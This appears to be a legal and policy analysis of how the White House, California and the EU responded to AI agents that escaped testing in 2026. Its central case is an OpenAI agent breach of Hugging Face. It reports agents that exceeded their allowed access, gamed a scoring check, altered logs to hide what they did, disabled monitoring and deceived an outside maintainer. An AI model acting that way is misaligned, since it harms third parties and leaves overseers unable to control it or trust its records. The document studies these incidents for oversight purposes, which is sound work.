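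The accord had no dates, so the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some with them. These dates appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
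| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own.

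The order of the deadlines limits what auditors and boards can do at first. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against. The board committee is meant to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so it can check then whether they exist but hardly whether they work. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadlines that do exist.

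### Are voluntary commitments enough?

Speed is the strongest argument for the White House's approach. Officials completed the testing framework within 60 days of the order, and the accord's signatories are due to hire auditors about three months after signing. Illinois, which passed its law in July 2026, will not require outside audits until 2028. Six companies that start arranging audits now will probably be better prepared for Illinois's requirement, and legislators could learn from their experience what an AI audit can establish. But this comparison slightly overstates the accord's speed, because the accord sets a date only for hiring auditors, not for completing the audits.

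Supporters can also argue that companies share more with a government they regard as a partner. Developers had already given CAISI versions of their models without safeguards under voluntary agreements, and an agency that could fine them might have received less. BGR called the order's voluntary framework a workable starting point. The argument holds for developers that want to cooperate, but a developer with an embarrassing test result has the most reason to stay out, and a voluntary scheme cannot require it to take part.

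The NSA also has an advantage in that it knows about attack methods and foreign hackers that no private auditor could lawfully study, and a classified test can use that knowledge. This is a reason to give the NSA a part in testing whether or not the testing is voluntary, since Congress could require developers to submit models to the same classified test.

Self-policing is least reliable when keeping a promise conflicts with a company's interests. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Under the accord, a board committee is supposed to hear such warnings, and an outside auditor might make them harder to ignore. But the committee is part of the company, and the auditor's reports go to it. Illinois, by contrast, will require developers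 to publish redacted audit reports, so customers, journalists and the attorney general can object.

The commitments also depend on an administration that has often changed its mind. Trump rejected one order in May and signed a weaker one twelve days later. His officials dropped their restriction on British testing within weeks. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". A later president could revoke Trump's order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's, which included several similar tasks.

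For these reasons, the White House measures make more sense as a step toward legislation than as a replacement for it. They got companies to begin work that no federal law required, and the accord leaves room for its measures to become law. Until Congress acts, a signatory can still release a model after finding its own controls inadequate, and the federal government's clearest way to stop the release is an improvised restriction like the one it placed on Anthropic in June.

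## Did incident reporting laws cover the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face?

Incident reporting laws probably did not cover the breach. California's SB 53 was the only state law on AI incident reporting in force in July 2026, and the office that receives the reports said the breach did not meet the law's threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require injury, death or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth concerns models that deceive their developer. Evidence published in late August makes it less clear than state officials suggested whether the breach was an incident of this kind.

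### The breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the test cut off from the internet. But the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it disclosed its role on 21 July. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made widely available on 9 July.

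Between 9 and 13 July the agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions, according to Hugging Face figures in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed and kept attacking to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's scoring program did not make. The agents also used accounts on four other online services. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no sign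 of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July the company linked its own agents to the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

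### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. The New York and Illinois laws set shorter deadlines, but they would not have made any more incidents reportable if they had already been in force.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
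| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this level |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

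According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the legislature added the third row's condition about death or bodily injury in its final amendments. Without that condition, losing control of a model could have been enough to require a report, and OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that it controlled agents that were attacking another company without its knowledge.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

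The fourth kind has several elements, and an incident must meet all of them. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each one uncertain.

The agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But they might instead have used every means they could find, without hiding anything, and the public did not yet know which.

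OpenAI's full report on 26 August supplied much of the missing evidence. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) said that some models had tried to conceal misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored the test and also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

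SB 53 requires deception "against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", but it does not require that a person be deceived. A company that runs huge numbers of agents has to do much of its monitoring with software. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were fooling software and not people. Its report found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", though the company did not answer when Reuters asked whether there had been some. Tampering with logs fits the law's wording fairly well, but tricking a scoring program fits less well because a test score measures a model's ability and does not restrain it.

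The next element excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of prepared targets, so Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Some of the earlier misconduct also took place outside any evaluation. The first message that one agent left for others dates from a training run on 12 May.

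The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI make severe harm somewhat more possible, and that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the scale of disaster the law describes.

The case that SB 53 covered the breach is stronger than its opponents acknowledge. The law counts only certain kinds of incident towards catastrophic risk, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The breach was a small example of both. It only had to show that a billion dollars of damage had become materially more likely, not cause that damage. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

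By the end of August, there was a reasonable argument that the breach met every element. But SB 53 does not define "materially" or say what the risk should be compared with, so a developer could also decide in good faith that it had nothing to report. This rule is much weaker than the precautionary one Anthropic and OpenAI applied to their own models in 2025, because it makes uncertainty about the danger a reason not to report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, since officials need incident reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or the risk has grown.

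### What California officials said

Two Assembly committees held a hearing on 10 August, with the breach high on the agenda. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, Snow did not answer directly but described working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. Snow said the state had learned of them through voluntary public disclosure and that Cal OES had since briefed developers on their reporting obligations.

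Snow did not go through the law's elements, and it isn't clear that anyone at the hearing had the deception clause in mind. The California Assembly's background paper described SB 53 as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and Bauer-Kahan summarized it similarly. Both summaries left out the deception clause, the only one that could have covered the breach. The hearing also took place 16 days before OpenAI published its evidence that some models had altered records.

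OpenAI's witness told the committees that the company could not yet give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the breach because its investigation was still under way. By then, 21 days had passed since OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. If the breach was reportable, SB 53's 15-day deadline expired on about 4 August. The law lets a developer file a first report and amend it later, which suggests that an unfinished investigation is not a good reason to wait.

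Cal OES later defended the narrow definition. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is sensible, because Cal OES has so few staff assigned to the law that it could do little with a report of every stolen password. But a reporting law meant to alert officials to new dangers should cover this summer's intrusions, which Snow had described as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising the live systems of uninvolved parties.

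Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", but did not accuse any company of a specific violation. Outsiders cannot easily check, because what developers send to Cal OES is confidential.

Even a mandatory report might have given the state little information. SB 53 requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's first blog post contained more than that. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

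When disclosure is voluntary, however, the company decides what outsiders may examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study less than three weeks of activity, although its staff had noticed signs of trouble in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that their report was good but said almost nothing about "OpenAI's organizational failures". The state attorney general's investigation and the European Commission's inquiries may address those questions, but neither began with an incident report under SB 53.

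### Other incidents nobody had to report

SB 53's reporting requirements also did not cover several other incidents in 2026. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet, and the organisations had names similar to those of the fictional targets. Anthropic's witness at the August hearing said the models had believed they were still inside the exercise. If so, they were not deceiving Anthropic, and since nobody was injured, the cases fit none of the four kinds of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report. One of the models was also not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models.

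Meta disclosed a similar intrusion into an outside organisation's systems. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an incident in May, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reported that SB 53 covered neither incident. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that a different unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

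UK AISI's test that same month showed another gap. Mythos 5 created fake identities to deceive an outside software maintainer, but the fourth kind of incident covers only deception of the developer.

Anthropic's review is good evidence for wider reporting. The company found its three cases because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Without the announcement, Anthropic and the organisations whose systems its models had entered might still not know about them. KQED raised the concern that other companies may have had similar incidents and chosen not to disclose them.

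### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach, and the bill's text gives his claim considerable support. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. Two of its four categories of incident closely match the breach: a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither category requires deception or injury, and the bill has no exception for tests.

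Wiener's claim omits a demanding condition in the bill, that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that the breach revealed an existing risk without increasing it. Read strictly literally, the condition is harder to meet than SB 53's, which requires only that an incident demonstrate that the risk has increased. But a court would probably have hesitated to read the bill so literally, because few incidents would then have qualified. The agents had also obtained working credentials and control of live servers, which increased the danger more directly. Wiener is probably right, though the answer is less certain than Mission Local's quotation suggests.

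New York's original bill avoided this difficulty. It covered incidents that provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesperson for its Senate author told the San Francisco Public Press that these could include events that had not yet led to harm. New York dropped that wording when it adopted California's definition.

A 72-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference in July, since OpenAI went public a day after connecting its agents to the breach, but it could have mattered a great deal in May. Under SB 1047, the deadline ran from when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If that had counted as an incident, the attorney general would have learned of it in time to ask the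 company about its response before the attack.

It is harder to show that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Calvin argued that the bill would have started mandatory audits and required companies to take further precautions against losing control. The bill required reasonable care to keep models from posing unreasonable risks, with no exemption for testing. But its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". Annual audits would have begun only in 2026, so OpenAI's first might not have been finished by July. The bill's shutdown requirement would have helped little until somebody noticed that the model was out of control.

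### Proposals to repair the law

Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting depend on what officials could learn from an incident. Developers would report events that were unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach fits all three descriptions. To limit the burden of reporting, they suggest that companies first send a brief notice, then a full report after they have dealt with the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

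They would also give an agency power to adjust the reporting rules and to investigate. The state could then drop a category once officials understood it well, and follow up on questions that a short report leaves open. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, it has a reason to carry out fewer of them, so the law should also set minimum requirements for the assessments.

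Anthropic's witness at the hearing proposed reviewing who SB 53 covers. The witness said that less capable models were now also doing dangerous things, and that legislators should consider whether the training compute threshold for a "frontier" model is still right.

Kahn and Forlini (2026) noted on 22 July, in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had called for more regulation. But by 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive wanted to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

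On 21 August, OpenAI then made its own request to extend SB 53 to training and testing. It defined the serious incidents that developers would have to watch for as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition drops the requirements for injury and deception, and would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably Anthropic's three cases.

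OpenAI's definition depends on harm to outsiders. It might not cover the hijacked German website, unless the agents could also have reached confidential information there. It would not cover what agents did inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. The unauthorised internet access in May might also fall outside it, although that was the warning the company most needed to act on. A rule that also covered serious failures of a developer's own controls would be closer to Arnold and Llerena's proposal and to SB 1047.

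The Next Web also reported a cynical reading of the request, that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models' hacking ability and then take credit for restraining them. Calvin often criticizes the company but welcomed this specific proposal. The idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, Calvin wrote, and hearing it from OpenAI helped.

### What California enacted

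OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, and the amendments apparently did not pass. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale of what Newsom had signed by the 30 September deadline, highlights two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, but no change to SB 53's reporting rules. Neither auditing law requires a developer to tell the state about a breach.

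OpenAI had backed both bills on 9 September. Its chief global affairs officer promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) to keep supporting state legislation until Congress adopted mandatory national rules. OpenAI also endorsed two other Californian bills that day, one on child safety and one on biological threats from AI (Nair, 2026). Newsom signed the child safety bill, SB 1119, the next day.

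SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident therefore appears unchanged since July. New York and Illinois will begin applying it on 1 January 2027.

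## What have regulators done with their enforcement powers?

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the breach of Hugging Face, and the European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. By early December no court had ruled on the lawsuit, and the Commission had neither opened a formal investigation nor fined either company. The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, the stage that SB 53 and the AI Act both cover least well. California avoided this weakness by suing under general laws much older than SB 53. The Commission has to argue that the AI Act covers a developer's own testing.

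### California's case against OpenAI

On 30 September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of a formal investigation of the breach. His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

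The title page of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". It protects the public as well as competitors, and a statement can be fraudulent under it if it is likely to mislead people, even if the company did not intend to. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but that it did not follow its own policies.

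The second is the law of public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that harms health or interferes with the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people, as when a factory pollutes a neighbourhood's air. The section Bonta cites allows public officials to stop or remove a nuisance. In his view, OpenAI's testing threatens any computer or network connected to the internet, so the whole public bears the risk.

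SB 53 does not appear on the title page or in Bonta's opening allegations. A violation of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim without being a separate claim, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a business practice as "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other statute.

### What Bonta alleges and how OpenAI replied

Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could carry out cyberattacks, deliberately removed their safeguards for experiments, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the breach, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds the allegation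 that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring system described in its Preparedness Framework.

Many of these facts come from OpenAI's own reports, so the parties will probably argue more about what the company knew and promised than about what the agents did. They may dispute how OpenAI learned it had lost control. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but that was three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

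The most important new allegation is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is good evidence that such failures were common but poor evidence of their severity, because it could include both an agent briefly visiting a forbidden website and one taking over a server. Bonta's introduction describes a few serious cases, including attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases holding health information. SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report few, if any, of the more than 80 incidents.

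Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, the state had to sue without much of the internal evidence that would show what executives knew.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Pusateri also said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging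 Face hack*).

The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar intrusions, and on 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If every leading developer had the same kind of failure, it is harder to portray OpenAI as unusually reckless. But the deception claim depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was true, so other companies' failures do not rebut it.

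### What the state wants

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, abate the alleged nuisance, and give up profits from the conduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, also per violation, so the total under either law depends on how a court counts violations.

If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the penalty would be:

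80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000

If each of the roughly 17,600 hacking actions against Hugging Face counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $88 million. A court might instead count misleading statements or the people who received them, which could make the maximum far larger for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. The court can also set the penalty below the maximum.

The order to change practices could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. A judge could, for example, require live monitoring of every test or forbid any route to the internet. OpenAI might respond that an order is unnecessary because it has already fixed the problem. Bonta has prepared for that argument by citing an early October report in which OpenAI said it had discovered that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

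### Why use an older law?

Several features of SB 53, the new AI law, make the older laws more attractive to prosecutors here.

SB 53's reporting rules probably did not cover the breach. Its duty to follow a published framework may not help the state either, because the monitoring promises that Bonta relies on are in the Preparedness Framework, not in the narrower document that OpenAI now designates for SB 53. Breaking those promises in July might not have violated SB 53, but it can still make OpenAI's public statements misleading under the Unfair Competition Law. Separating its legal commitments from its voluntary ones therefore gives OpenAI less protection than it may have expected.

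The state might have used SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would then have had to connect OpenAI's statements to a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines, and OpenAI could have relied on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the general law, the state doesn't have to show a connection to catastrophe or prove bad faith.

SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty for a past violation, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change its future behavior. Courts have also spent decades interpreting the older laws. No court has yet interpreted SB 53, so a case under it could take years to settle basic definitions, such as what "materially increased" risk means.

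Public nuisance is the less certain of Bonta's two theories. Courts developed it for physical conditions in a particular place, and OpenAI can argue that a risk of future hacking is too remote and too widely spread to qualify. California courts have applied the theory broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing its dangers. But that paint was already in homes, while much of the harm Bonta wants to prevent has not happened yet.

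It is also reasonable to object that regulating AI through broad laws gives companies little warning of what they must do, and that a judge with no technical staff would be writing rules for a single developer. The legislature could have avoided these problems by including duties in SB 53 that apply during testing, as OpenAI proposed in August. Until it adds them, an imperfect general law may be the only means of enforcement against this kind of failure.

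A legal non-profit sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### The Commission's powers and its first requests

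The European Commission, by contrast, can use a law written for AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, evaluate the model, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing an information request is itself an offence, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

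The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission started in August by sending providers of the most advanced models around the world broad questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

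OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The investigations had not opened by 6 December. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A formal investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

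The Commission already has one possible violation to examine. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. A missing report is easier to prove than inadequate safeguards, but the Commission still has to show that the Act required the report, which depends on how far the law applies to testing.

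### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion.

On a narrow reading of the Commission's powers, it cannot act over a model that is still in development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a product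 reaches the market. On that view, the Act may not cover a company that never offered its model to anyone.

The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission less than it first appears to. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data about it. OpenAI intended its test to stay inside a closed environment. The agents did act in real conditions, but it would be odd to describe an unplanned attack on another company as a trial of the system's intended purpose.

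The Commission has defended a broader reading in two ways that are not fully consistent. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. An unnamed official then told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face, which operates globally, and the breach also affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

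Under the first argument, a regulator would have a reason to inspect a laboratory before anything goes wrong, while under the second it could act only after a model escaped. The second is easier to defend because it would not affect ordinary research, but the exemption depends on whether a company has placed a model on the market or put it into service, and it has no rule for models that escape.

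The lifecycle argument is most convincing for a model that the company later sells. The Act expects a provider to have evaluated the model and reduced its risks by the day of release, so the provider could not sensibly carry out duties that began only then. The argument is much weaker for an experimental model that never leaves the company, and most of the activity against Hugging Face came from such a model.

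Some of it, however, came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made widely available the day the attack began. The Commission could therefore argue that OpenAI had failed to manage the risks of a model already on the market, which may be its best way around the exemption. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with the cyber filters switched off, which it never offered to customers. But the Act regulates the underlying model as well as the products built on it, so removing a filter does not necessarily create a new model.

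The same uncertainty affects incident reports. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it to. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the Act did require the report but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. If the law covers an escape only when one of the agents runs on a released model, whether a developer has to report it would depend partly on luck.

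Even if the Commission wins this argument, it may struggle to fine OpenAI for the breach itself. The attack ended on 13 July, almost three weeks before the Commission's fining powers began on 2 August. OpenAI's duties were already law, but the company could object to a penalty that was not yet available when it acted. A fine for giving a false or incomplete answer to a Commission request, or for failing to correct weak safeguards after that date, would avoid this problem.

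Politicians in Brussels disagree more about how to use the law than about the law itself. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the Commission to give the AI Office more political support, money and technical expertise. According to Euronews, the Scientific Panel that advises the Commission warned in October that leading labs were investing in more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported.

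### Comparing the two routes

| | California | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Law | Unfair competition and public nuisance | AI Act |
| Formal demands for information | Subpoena on 30 September | Broad requests in August, requests about the incidents by mid-October |
| Stage in early December | Lawsuit filed on 16 November | Assessing replies, with formal investigations planned |
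| Known evidence | Admission of more than 80 losses of control, and mostly public material | Voluntary documents and unpublished replies |
| Possible results | Court-ordered changes, loss of profits, $2,500 per violation from each defendant | Limits on a model's sale in the EU, fine of up to 3% of turnover |

California has moved faster than the Commission so far. It sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role, while the Commission had still not opened a case four months after gaining its powers. But OpenAI can contest California's legal theories before any trial. A settlement could end the case sooner, probably without a ruling on whether unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance. The Commission can reach a decision without going to court first, although the company could then appeal to the EU's courts.

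The lawsuit should also produce more public evidence. If it survives OpenAI's early objections, the state can question employees under oath and ask the court to order the release of internal messages, and some of this would probably appear in public filings. The Commission can demand documents and access to the models, and its specialists may learn more about what went wrong, but it keeps much of what it receives confidential. It is also asking Anthropic for information, so it can compare how the two companies contained similar models.

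The Commission can threaten a much larger fine, but its power to restrict sales is limited. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had fixed the problem, or shut down one model and switch to another. Removing a model from the European market also would not stop OpenAI from testing its successor in California, where a judge could order the company to change how it runs the tests. Pandit suggests that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their commitments under the EU code, and state what they could require after an incident, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

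A California judgment would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would surely study it. If the EU's courts accepted the Commission's reading of the exemption, the AI Act would cover escapes from testing at every company that sells such models in Europe. If they rejected it, the Commission could not close the gap itself, because only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change the Act.

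## Were the rules a response to the announcements, and was it right to wait for evidence?

The rules were mostly not a response to the announcements. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*), more than four months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The announcements could still have changed what the rules contained or who voted for them. There is good evidence that developers' warnings about thresholds changed SB 53 for a few weeks in the summer of 2025, but little evidence that the announcements won it any votes.

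### Europe

The Commission published the EU code on 10 July 2025, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, but the experts who led the work on its safety chapter had by then been drafting for nine months. Their statement, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names Claude Opus 4 only as an example of a model the rules cover, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and doesn't mention ASL-3. The code's risk tiers resemble the logic of ASL-3, but companies had been publishing similar frameworks since 2023, and the code's third draft, from March 2025, already had much in common with them.

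The AI Office was also poorly equipped to respond to such news. The chairs wrote that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the office. They asked the Commission to create a foresight unit to do this.

### California and New York

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, cited the ASL-3 announcement, noting that Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The announcement was one of several pieces of evidence that the dangers had grown since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In February Anthropic had warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3. In April OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Google had reported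 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Opus 4 therefore confirmed a trend the companies had already described. The March draft of the report had also proposed the main remedies in the final version, including transparency and outside evaluation.

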